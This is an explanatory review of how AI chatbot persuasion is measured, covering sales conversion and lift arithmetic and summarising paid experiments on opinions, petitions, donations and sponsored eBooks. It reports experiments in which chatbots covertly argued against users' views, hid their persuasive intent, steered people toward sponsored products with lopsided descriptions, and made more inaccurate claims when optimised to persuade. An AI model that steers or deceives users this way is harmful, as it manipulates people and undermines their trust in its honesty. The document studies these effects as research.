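# What commercial conversion data could reveal about how persuasive AI is in real use

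## Persuasion, conversion and cause

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence systems, chiefly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Shops, charities and political campaigns now use chatbots to talk with customers, donors and voters. Researchers have studied how persuasive these systems are mostly by paying volunteers to talk with a chatbot and measuring what changes. Chatbots do well in these experiments, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found them more persuasive than expert humans. There is much less evidence about how persuasive chatbots are when people aren't paid to listen. The best evidence is probably in companies' sales records, which show who saw an offer, who opened a chat and who bought. Interpreting these records requires a few ideas from economics and marketing.

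### What counts as persuasion

In *Persuasion*, a review of the economic evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) define a persuasive communication as a message whose sender has at least a potential interest in changing what the recipient does. They include both messages that inform and messages that merely appeal, but exclude payment and coercion. This exclusion matters for sales data. If a shop's chatbot convinces a customer to buy a tent by explaining how it handles wind, that is persuasion. If it gives the customer a 10% voucher, part of the sale is due to the price cut. The log may show a chat followed by an order in both cases.

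Manipulation is usually treated as a harmful kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, a special case of manipulation, deliberately plants false beliefs. Coercion takes options away, and nudging changes how options are presented.

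Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main theories by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that some philosophers doubt any definition will work. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, fits misdirection but does not easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices. The distinction also matters in law. The EU's AI Act bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting people's vulnerabilities only if the distortion goes beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

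Order records don't capture any of this. A sale looks the same in the database whether the customer bought on good advice or because the chatbot falsely claimed the last tent was about to sell. Transcripts help only partly, because the frequency of manipulative cues may not indicate how persuasive a model was. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

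Friction reduction means raising sales by making a product easier to find, understand or buy, without changing what people want. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a large online retailer that added AI to seven parts of its business. One addition interpreted and translated search queries, which could help a shopper searching in Polish find a lamp she already wanted. The retailer's sales chatbot and AI-written product descriptions are harder to classify, because their text might inform shoppers, appeal to them or do both, and Fang and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two.

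Persuading shoppers and saving them effort can overlap. A chatbot that tells a shopper a jacket is waterproof sends her an informative message, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow would call persuasion, and also saves her from looking it up. No clear rule settles such cases. The distinction still matters to anyone worried about persuasive AI, because a 3% rise in sales from a better search box is not evidence that AI can talk people into things.

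### Conversion, lift and the holdout group

A conversion is whatever action the seller or campaigner wants people to take, such as a purchase, donation, sign-up or signature. The conversion rate is the share of visitors, or of people contacted, who take that action.

A small online shop selling camping gear might install a chatbot and, for one month, randomly decide whether each of 20,000 visitors gets the chat button. The visitors who don't get it are the holdout group.

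| | Offered the chat | Holdout group |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Opened the chat | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bought something | 220 | 200 |
| Buyers who had chatted | 80 | 0 |

Suppose the owner looks only at the chat log. Of the 1,000 visitors who chatted, 80 bought, a conversion rate of 8%. Of the 9,000 who ignored the button, 140 bought, or 1.6%, so the chatbot seems to multiply the conversion rate by five.

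But in the holdout group, which had no chatbot, 200 of 10,000 visitors bought something, compared with 220 of 10,000 when a chatbot was available. The lift, meaning the extra conversions the chatbot caused, is 20 orders, so about 60 of the 80 buyers who chatted would have bought anyway. Someone who asks whether a tent fits a particular rucksack is usually already close to buying the tent, so a high conversion rate among chat users mainly reflects who chooses to chat.

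The same lift can also be correctly reported as 0.2 percentage points in absolute terms or 10% more sales in relative terms, which sound quite different.

Marketers had this problem long before chatbots. In 1912 a mail-order advertiser named Shryer reported response rates for classified adverts that carried a code for customers to quote in their replies. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in the working-paper version of their review, explain that this method measures persuasion poorly because Shryer did not place the adverts at random and nobody could observe how many customers would have ordered without them. Crediting a sale to the last chat or click before it, which marketers call attribution, also doesn't show whether the customer would have bought anyway.

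Randomised tests need large groups. With 10,000 visitors in each group, a gap of 20 orders could easily be luck. To have a good chance of detecting a true lift of 0.2 percentage points, the shop would need roughly 80,000 visitors per group. A large platform gets that many in minutes, but academics who pay each participant rarely reach that number. The arithmetic that follows treats the shop's figures as exact.

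### From the offer to the person who takes it up

The 0.2 points are an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to the offer, including the 9,000 who ignored it. Exposure means receiving the message or having the conversation. Assignment and exposure can differ widely even when a company controls the channel. When a retailer studied by Fang and colleagues tested AI-written push notifications, only about 40% of the customers in the treatment group received one.

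Dividing the effect of assignment on purchases by its effect on chatting is safer than comparing only the exposed people with the holdout group, because people who choose exposure differ from people who do not. Assignment raised purchases by 0.2 points and chatting by 10 points, so the average effect on a person who chatted is 0.2/0.10, or 2 points. This calculation works only if the button does not affect people who leave it alone. It would fail if, for example, a pop-up annoyed some visitors into leaving.

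DellaVigna and Gentzkow go one step further and adjust for people who need no persuading. Their persuasion rate, written f, is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive the message and would not have acted without it:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who take the action.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message.
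- y0 is the share who would act with no message at all. Where nobody can observe it, yC stands in.

In the shop, 2.0% of people buy without the chatbot and 2.2% buy when it is offered, and 10% of those offered it use it. So f = 100 × (0.022 − 0.020)/(0.10 − 0) × 1/(1 − 0.020) ≈ 2%. This means the chatbot led about two of every hundred people who used it and would not have bought without it to buy.

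The last term barely matters here, because 98% of visitors were not going to buy. It can matter a great deal elsewhere. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a mailing raises turnout by one point, but f is 50% because only 10% of the target group received the mailing and 80% would have voted regardless. They add that f is an average that varies with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs, so a rate found in one setting should not be carried over to another.

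A deeper problem is that the formula takes y0 from the whole population, but the people who receive the message may be unusual. Jun and Lee (2018) worked this out formally in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. In the shop, 60 of the 1,000 chatters would have bought anyway, which leaves 940 to persuade. The chatbot persuaded 20 of them, so the true rate among chatters is 2.1%, close to the formula's 2.0%. The error can be much larger. If half the population would act regardless, and a campaign reaches 10% of people, all from the other half, and persuades every one of them, the true rate is 100% but the formula gives 200%, which is impossible for a share.

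f also doesn't describe every visitor. For all 9,800 visitors in the offered group who would not have bought without the chatbot, the shop's data are consistent with a persuasion rate anywhere from 0.2%, if the chatbot would have persuaded none of those who ignored it, to 91%, if it would have persuaded all of them. Jun and Lee show that data usually yield only a range like this unless everyone offered the message takes it up and nobody else gets it. Their results also assume that the message never deters someone who would otherwise have acted, but a pushy sales chatbot may do that.

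### Capability and deployed effect

A model's persuasive capability is how much it can influence people who are paying attention, while its deployed effect is its influence on everyone it might have reached in ordinary use, whether or not they paid attention.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert persuasion during ordinary use with a single openly persuasive conversation in the same sample. They built a general-purpose assistant, recruited people to use it, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them after four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation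 about basic income. The single conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert argument. Expressed as votes on a monthly payment, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 point, and the 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Low exposure explains part of the gap. The assistant mentioned basic income to only 60% of the covert group, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But dividing by exposure, as with the shop, raises the covert effect only to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the overt one. The covert conversations probably also contained too little about basic income, since the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the overt chat. Chances to bring up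 basic income are probably even rarer in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week.

### Four factors

A message's effect in deployment is the number of people who still think or act differently some time later. That number is the product of how many people the message reaches, what share of them engage with it, how much each engaged person changes, and how much of that change lasts.

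In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both how many people would talk to a chatbot and how much a chatbot changed people's views. They ran an advert on Meta's platforms offering $1 to anyone who would talk with a chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. In a separate paid experiment, a chatbot raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 13 points immediately afterwards and about 5 points five weeks later. If the people who answered the advert responded like the paid participants, the chatbot would have persuaded nine or ten of the 8,253 people at first, and about four would still have been persuaded five weeks later. These estimates may be too high, because the chat transcripts suggested that the paid participants were more persuadable or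 more willing than the people who answered the advert.

Doubling the chatbot's persuasive power would raise the number of people from four to seven, while getting one viewer in ten to talk would raise it to about forty. At these numbers, engagement matters more than persuasive power. A more persuasive model would not necessarily increase engagement and could even reduce it, since more forceful persuasion can drive people away. Velez and colleagues found that users of the covertly persuasive assistant were less willing to keep using it or to recommend it.

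The fourth factor takes a different form for purchases. The customer may later return the product or cancel the subscription, or the sale may be one that would have happened the following month anyway.

Paid experiments mostly measure the third factor, because the researchers' budget determines reach and participants are paid to engage. Some, like that of Chen and colleagues, measure effects again weeks later, but few people outside a study are paid to listen to a chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that payment brings "a degree of captive attention", and suggest that the main bottleneck for AI persuasion in practice may be achieving any exposure or engagement at all.

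A company's sales records can help measure all four. Fang and colleagues' retailer could supply each customer's product views, clicks, orders and spending, along with ratings and a year of returns. Views help measure reach, clicks help measure engagement, and returns and later orders give some idea of what lasts. Measuring how much each person moves also requires a randomly chosen holdout group. Without one, the camping shop has no baseline to subtract from its 8%.

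## Paid experiments on opinions, petitions and donations

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of the main paid studies of AI persuasion: a study of what makes chatbots persuasive, a contest between chatbots and expert humans, and a pair of experiments on petitions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran a fourth study, on elections. All four use roughly the same design.

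### The standard design

Researchers recruit participants through a platform such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant reads a statement, for example that the government should build more council houses, and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns most participants to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement. The rest, the control group, usually chat with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their first ratings.

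People may change their answers simply because they spent ten minutes with a chatbot or were asked the same question twice. The neutral chat ensures that both groups have these experiences, so comparing the groups cancels out the effects. The first rating makes the estimate more precise because people's initial opinions explain much of their final answers.

If agreement averages 62 points in the persuaded group and 50 in the control group, the effect is 12 points. This doesn't show how many people changed sides, because everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a fifth of the group might have moved by 60 while the rest didn't move. So a 12-point effect on opinion is not comparable to a 12-point lift in sales. Experiments that count signatures or donors do measure a lift.

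Nearly everyone assigned to a conversation in these experiments has one, whereas 90% of visitors to the camping shop ignored the chat button. The researchers generally exclude people who quit before the conversation starts, and only about 2% to 5% of the rest leave before the final question. The measured effect is therefore close to the effect of exposure among people who are willing to talk.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

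Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, compared 19 language models on 707 political positions with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Across all the versions they tested, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more.

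Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more. Two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations with a record of how far each person's opinion had moved. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. The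 gain on commercial models was only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations gave no significant gain.

A company that stores its chatbot's transcripts and knows which customers bought something has similar data, and 56,283 conversations is not many for a large retailer. The AI Security Institute released only 24 example transcripts from the later contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the rest often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a persuasive model.

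The researchers also varied the chatbot's instructions. Telling it only to be as persuasive as it could produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27% more. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories. Tailoring the argument to what the researchers knew about each participant added only 0.4 points.

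The "facts" were checkable claims, and not all were true. An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But the settings that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

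The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election study, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In one test, the researchers told a model to make things up and it became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A chatbot told to give as many supporting facts as possible may run short of true ones.

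### Candidates and ballot measures

Opinions about presidential candidates moved much less. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of this remained a month later. Among about 500 people in Massachusetts whom Lin's team asked about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, probably because few voters had thought much about psychedelics and most had already made up their minds about Trump.

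Vargiu and Nai compare the 2 to 3 points with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because a shift on a scale isn't a vote. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* pointed out that someone could move from 100 to 98 and still vote the same way, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another referee doubted that people who volunteer to chat with a bot respond as ordinary voters would. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

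Similar experiments in Canada and Poland also found effects. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all of them had instructions to stick to the facts.

### The contest with human experts

Older research found little difference between AI and human persuaders. Huang and Wang (2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. According to the summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI was as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but worse at changing intentions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven later studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, though results varied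 widely between studies. Four of the seven compared single written messages, and the newest model in any of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

The contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026 used newer models, live conversation and much better-prepared human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and were instructed to argue from information.

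The human persuaders came in five classes, and most of them had a good deal of money at stake:

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour; about £8 bonus per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
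| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 bonus per conversation; same prizes; three weeks' notice and about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As above, with about £10 bonus per conversation and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants, who had spent three weeks trying to persuade 2,634 other people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves. The bonus for each conversation depended on how persuasive a person was compared with the AI.

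During coaching, the debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Coaching narrowed the gap more than the table shows, because the lead of 4.1 points compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the other four leads compare people with the AI's average across the first three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compare the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead falls from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

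The highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI led on all ten policies. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. This is the opinion result closest to a conversion rate.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. The constrained AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. The unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one.

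Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because speed and length let it make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the constraint and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number.

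The evidence that claims are the cause is weaker than the evidence that the constraint removed the lead. The constraint both shortened the messages and slowed them down, so it doesn't isolate the number of claims, and the 89% is a correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why claims would matter. Each one might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular listener, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

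Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A shop's customers may be no better at spotting inaccurate claims, so complaints and ratings may be a poor guide to how accurate its chatbot is.

### Donations to Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves.

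People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than people who had a neutral chat, or about 21p more each. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points over the neutral chat. The AI's lead of 14.7 points is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The paper's claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

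The conversion rate alone would have understated the difference between the AI and the canvassers. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and the AI's donors also gave 12.9p more on average.

The canvassers also had to type, although they normally talk to people. They couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues also banned them from pasting text, to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and accept that this may have slowed them down. A real fundraising team using text messages would have templates.

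### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers ran a follow-up that they had not preregistered. Of the 4,055 people in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

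The participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that survives for months can't just be people telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't settle what the other 11 points were, and some of them may have been politeness that wore off. The decline fits earlier results at shorter intervals. A month after the conversation, participants in the levers study kept 36% to 42% of the original effect.

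How much the decline matters depends on when the person has to act. If a donor gives right after the conversation, the charity keeps the money even if the donor later loses interest. Someone persuaded in June to vote a certain way in November has five months to return to their earlier view. Most online sales are more like the donation, because the customer can buy on the same site as the chat.

### Signing petitions, and the gap between opinion and action

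In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could give up at any point. The chatbot had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

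An AI conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave 8p more of their bonus to the organisation, and in the second they were 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p allocation to it rather than to an alternative.

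The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also gained the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second had eight versions, each with a different persuasion strategy, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was significantly different from zero. In the second experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the strategies was the best at getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

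This is a problem for anyone who ranks models by how far they move opinions, as most studies do. A developer might test five models, release the one that changes minds least because it seems safest, and then find that it gets as many people to sign or buy as the others do. The contest with human experts has a similar problem. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 in the donation experiment because it had done best at changing opinions, but another model might have raised more money.

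The two correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 15 and 8 data points. Their 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Each version in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so chance would change the rankings a little. In the second experiment, all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, which left little difference for opinion change to predict. It is safest to treat opinion change as an unproven guide to which model or prompt will get people to act. It is still good evidence that AI can persuade at all, since AI conversations changed both opinions and actions, and AI outperformed the canvassers on both.

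Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. Opinions shifted mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Facts may help mainly with changing sceptics' minds, and less with getting sympathisers to act. One of the better strategies for getting signatures was to help people plan when, where and how they would act.

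That makes the petition results look a little like friction reduction. If most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed, the chatbot was largely turning existing support into action, much as a shop assistant helps someone who came in wanting a tent. The chatbot still caused the signatures, but a 19.7-point lift doesn't mean it changed the minds of a fifth of the people who talked with it.

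### What paying people leaves out

Participants in these experiments earned about £12 an hour in most cases, and the conversation was part of the job. Hackenburg and his co-authors acknowledge this problem in all three papers. In the levers study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, which the researchers take as a sign that people found the conversations engaging. This is some evidence, but everyone there had already chosen to spend that time on a paid survey. The researchers also say it is unclear whether people would sustain such conversations voluntarily. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, where people used an assistant for their own purposes, the effect nearly vanished.

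Paying participants for their attention matters more for some results than others. If a chatbot persuades better because it fits 37 claims into a conversation, its advantage depends on people reading 294-word replies. A shopper on a phone might prefer 54-word replies like the debaters', and at that length the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters.

The stakes were also low. Participants gave away part of a £1 bonus they had just received, without having to enter a card number, and signing a petition required only an email address. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI may be more or less persuasive when the decision is a vote, a large donation or a monthly donation.

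The participants were also volunteers from an online panel. The levers study's main reply to this concern is that weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education made almost no difference, and that effects in such panels correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative surveys. The researchers conclude that the relative sizes of effects probably carry over even if the absolute sizes don't. Relative sizes help show which prompt works better, but a company deciding whether a chatbot is worth its cost needs the absolute size. In the contest with human experts, AI's lead was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups and held among people in their first session. But all of them had agreed to take part, and the researchers acknowledge that people who wouldn't agree may respond differently.

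Everyone in the contest talked with a stranger. A message from a friend or family doctor can be unusually effective, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. They also didn't test experienced salespeople or negotiators, who may do better than debaters and canvassers. Spoken conversation might help humans too, although the researchers cite evidence of only a small advantage for video over text in political messages.

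Finally, the participants saw no messages competing with the chatbot's. Vargiu and Nai note that in real politics people see many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. Shoppers can likewise open another tab and read reviews.

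## Paid experiments on buying and investing

A sales chatbot can redirect a purchase by persuading a customer who came for a tent to buy the sponsored brand instead of another. It can also create a purchase by persuading someone who would have bought nothing to buy a tent. Redirection benefits the sponsored brand and a marketplace that sells advertising, but it doesn't change the number of tents sold. Most controlled experiments on commercial persuasion measure redirection, because every participant has to choose something.

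*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments. Participants talked with a GPT-4 shopping assistant instructed to steer them subtly towards one of two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% didn't notice the steering. The purchase was hypothetical, but later experiments put money or goods at stake.

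### The sponsored-book experiment

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to count as sponsored, so someone choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

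Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without saying so.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed the sponsored book first among its recommendations, but gave every book its original description.
- Persuasion: the chat looked the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: participants also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books.
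- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Change in share keeping it after the researchers revealed the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
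| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

The chat groups used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

### What the instruction to persuade added

The chat placement and persuasion conditions used the same interface and models, and put the sponsored book in the same position. They differed only in the instructions, so the gap of 34.4 percentage points between them measures the effect of telling the models to persuade. The gap between search placement and chat placement, which estimates the effect of the chat format alone, was 4.4 points and could be due to chance.

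If sales of sponsored products rise after a shop replaces its search page with a chatbot, the cause might be the products' position, the chat format or the chatbot's arguments. A shop's records usually mix these effects together, but the shop could separate them by randomly varying the chatbot's instructions among live customers.

Everyone in the chat groups talked with a chatbot, so the persuasion rate is easy to calculate. Under chat placement, 73.2% of people picked an unsponsored book. The instruction to persuade lowered that share by 34.4 percentage points, so it changed the choice of 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked one. This assumes that the persuasion didn't put anyone off a sponsored book.

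The persuading chatbots used about 67 more words to describe a sponsored book than to describe the others, and they attached more caveats to the others. These caveats and perfunctory descriptions of the other books were the tactics most strongly associated with success. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each conversation. They rarely made outright false claims about the sponsored books.

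People may be easier to steer between books than between most other products. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so many participants probably found several books appealing and had little reason to insist on one. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may differ for electronics or financial products. They also note that real advertisers could match products to each customer's tastes, which might make persuasion stronger.

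### Labels and concealment

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning. This difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, but the label and warning may have helped somewhat. The labelled and concealed groups took part about two weeks after the others, so comparisons with those earlier groups are a little less reliable.

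Even with the warning and labels, 60% of participants reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the label without treating the chatbot's advice as biased. A field trial of sales calls tested a different disclosure, telling customers that the caller was a chatbot.

Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive but harder to detect. The researchers asked participants which books the chatbot had favoured and scored detection as the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. The average detection score was 17.9% for persuasion alone, 35.1% when the persuasion was labelled and 9.5% when it was concealed. People who noticed something usually identified the promoted books correctly, so the low scores mostly reflect people who noticed nothing.

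### Whether anyone bought more

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7%, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chatbots would raise this share. They argue that people in the persuasion groups must have genuinely wanted their books, since they were no more likely than other participants to take the cash.

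That is plausible, but it also means the experiment found that the chatbot shifted purchases toward sponsored books, with no clear increase in buying overall. Suppose people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate. Out of 100 people using search placement, about 33 would keep a book, and 7 of those books would be sponsored. Out of 100 people talking with the persuading chatbot, about 38 would keep a book, and 23 of those would be sponsored. Sponsored sales would triple, while total sales would rise by about five books per 100 people, which could be chance.

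The difference in keeping rates between persuasion and search placement could also be real. Its confidence interval runs from −4.7 to 13.8 points, and a rise from 33.1% to 37.6% would mean 14% more sales. With about 400 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect an increase that would matter a great deal to a retailer.

Giving up $1 is also a much weaker test than paying full price. In a pilot, participants almost always took the cash when offered $2, and the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so probably few of them would have bought their chosen book in a shop.

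When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again, some changed their minds. In the persuasion group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book switched to cash, and five people switched the other way. With search placement, 10 of 133 switched to cash. Most people stuck with their book, but a shop that steered customers this way might face more returns if customers found out. After collecting the data, the researchers learned that they couldn't deliver the eBooks and paid people the retail price instead, so this didn't affect anyone's choice.

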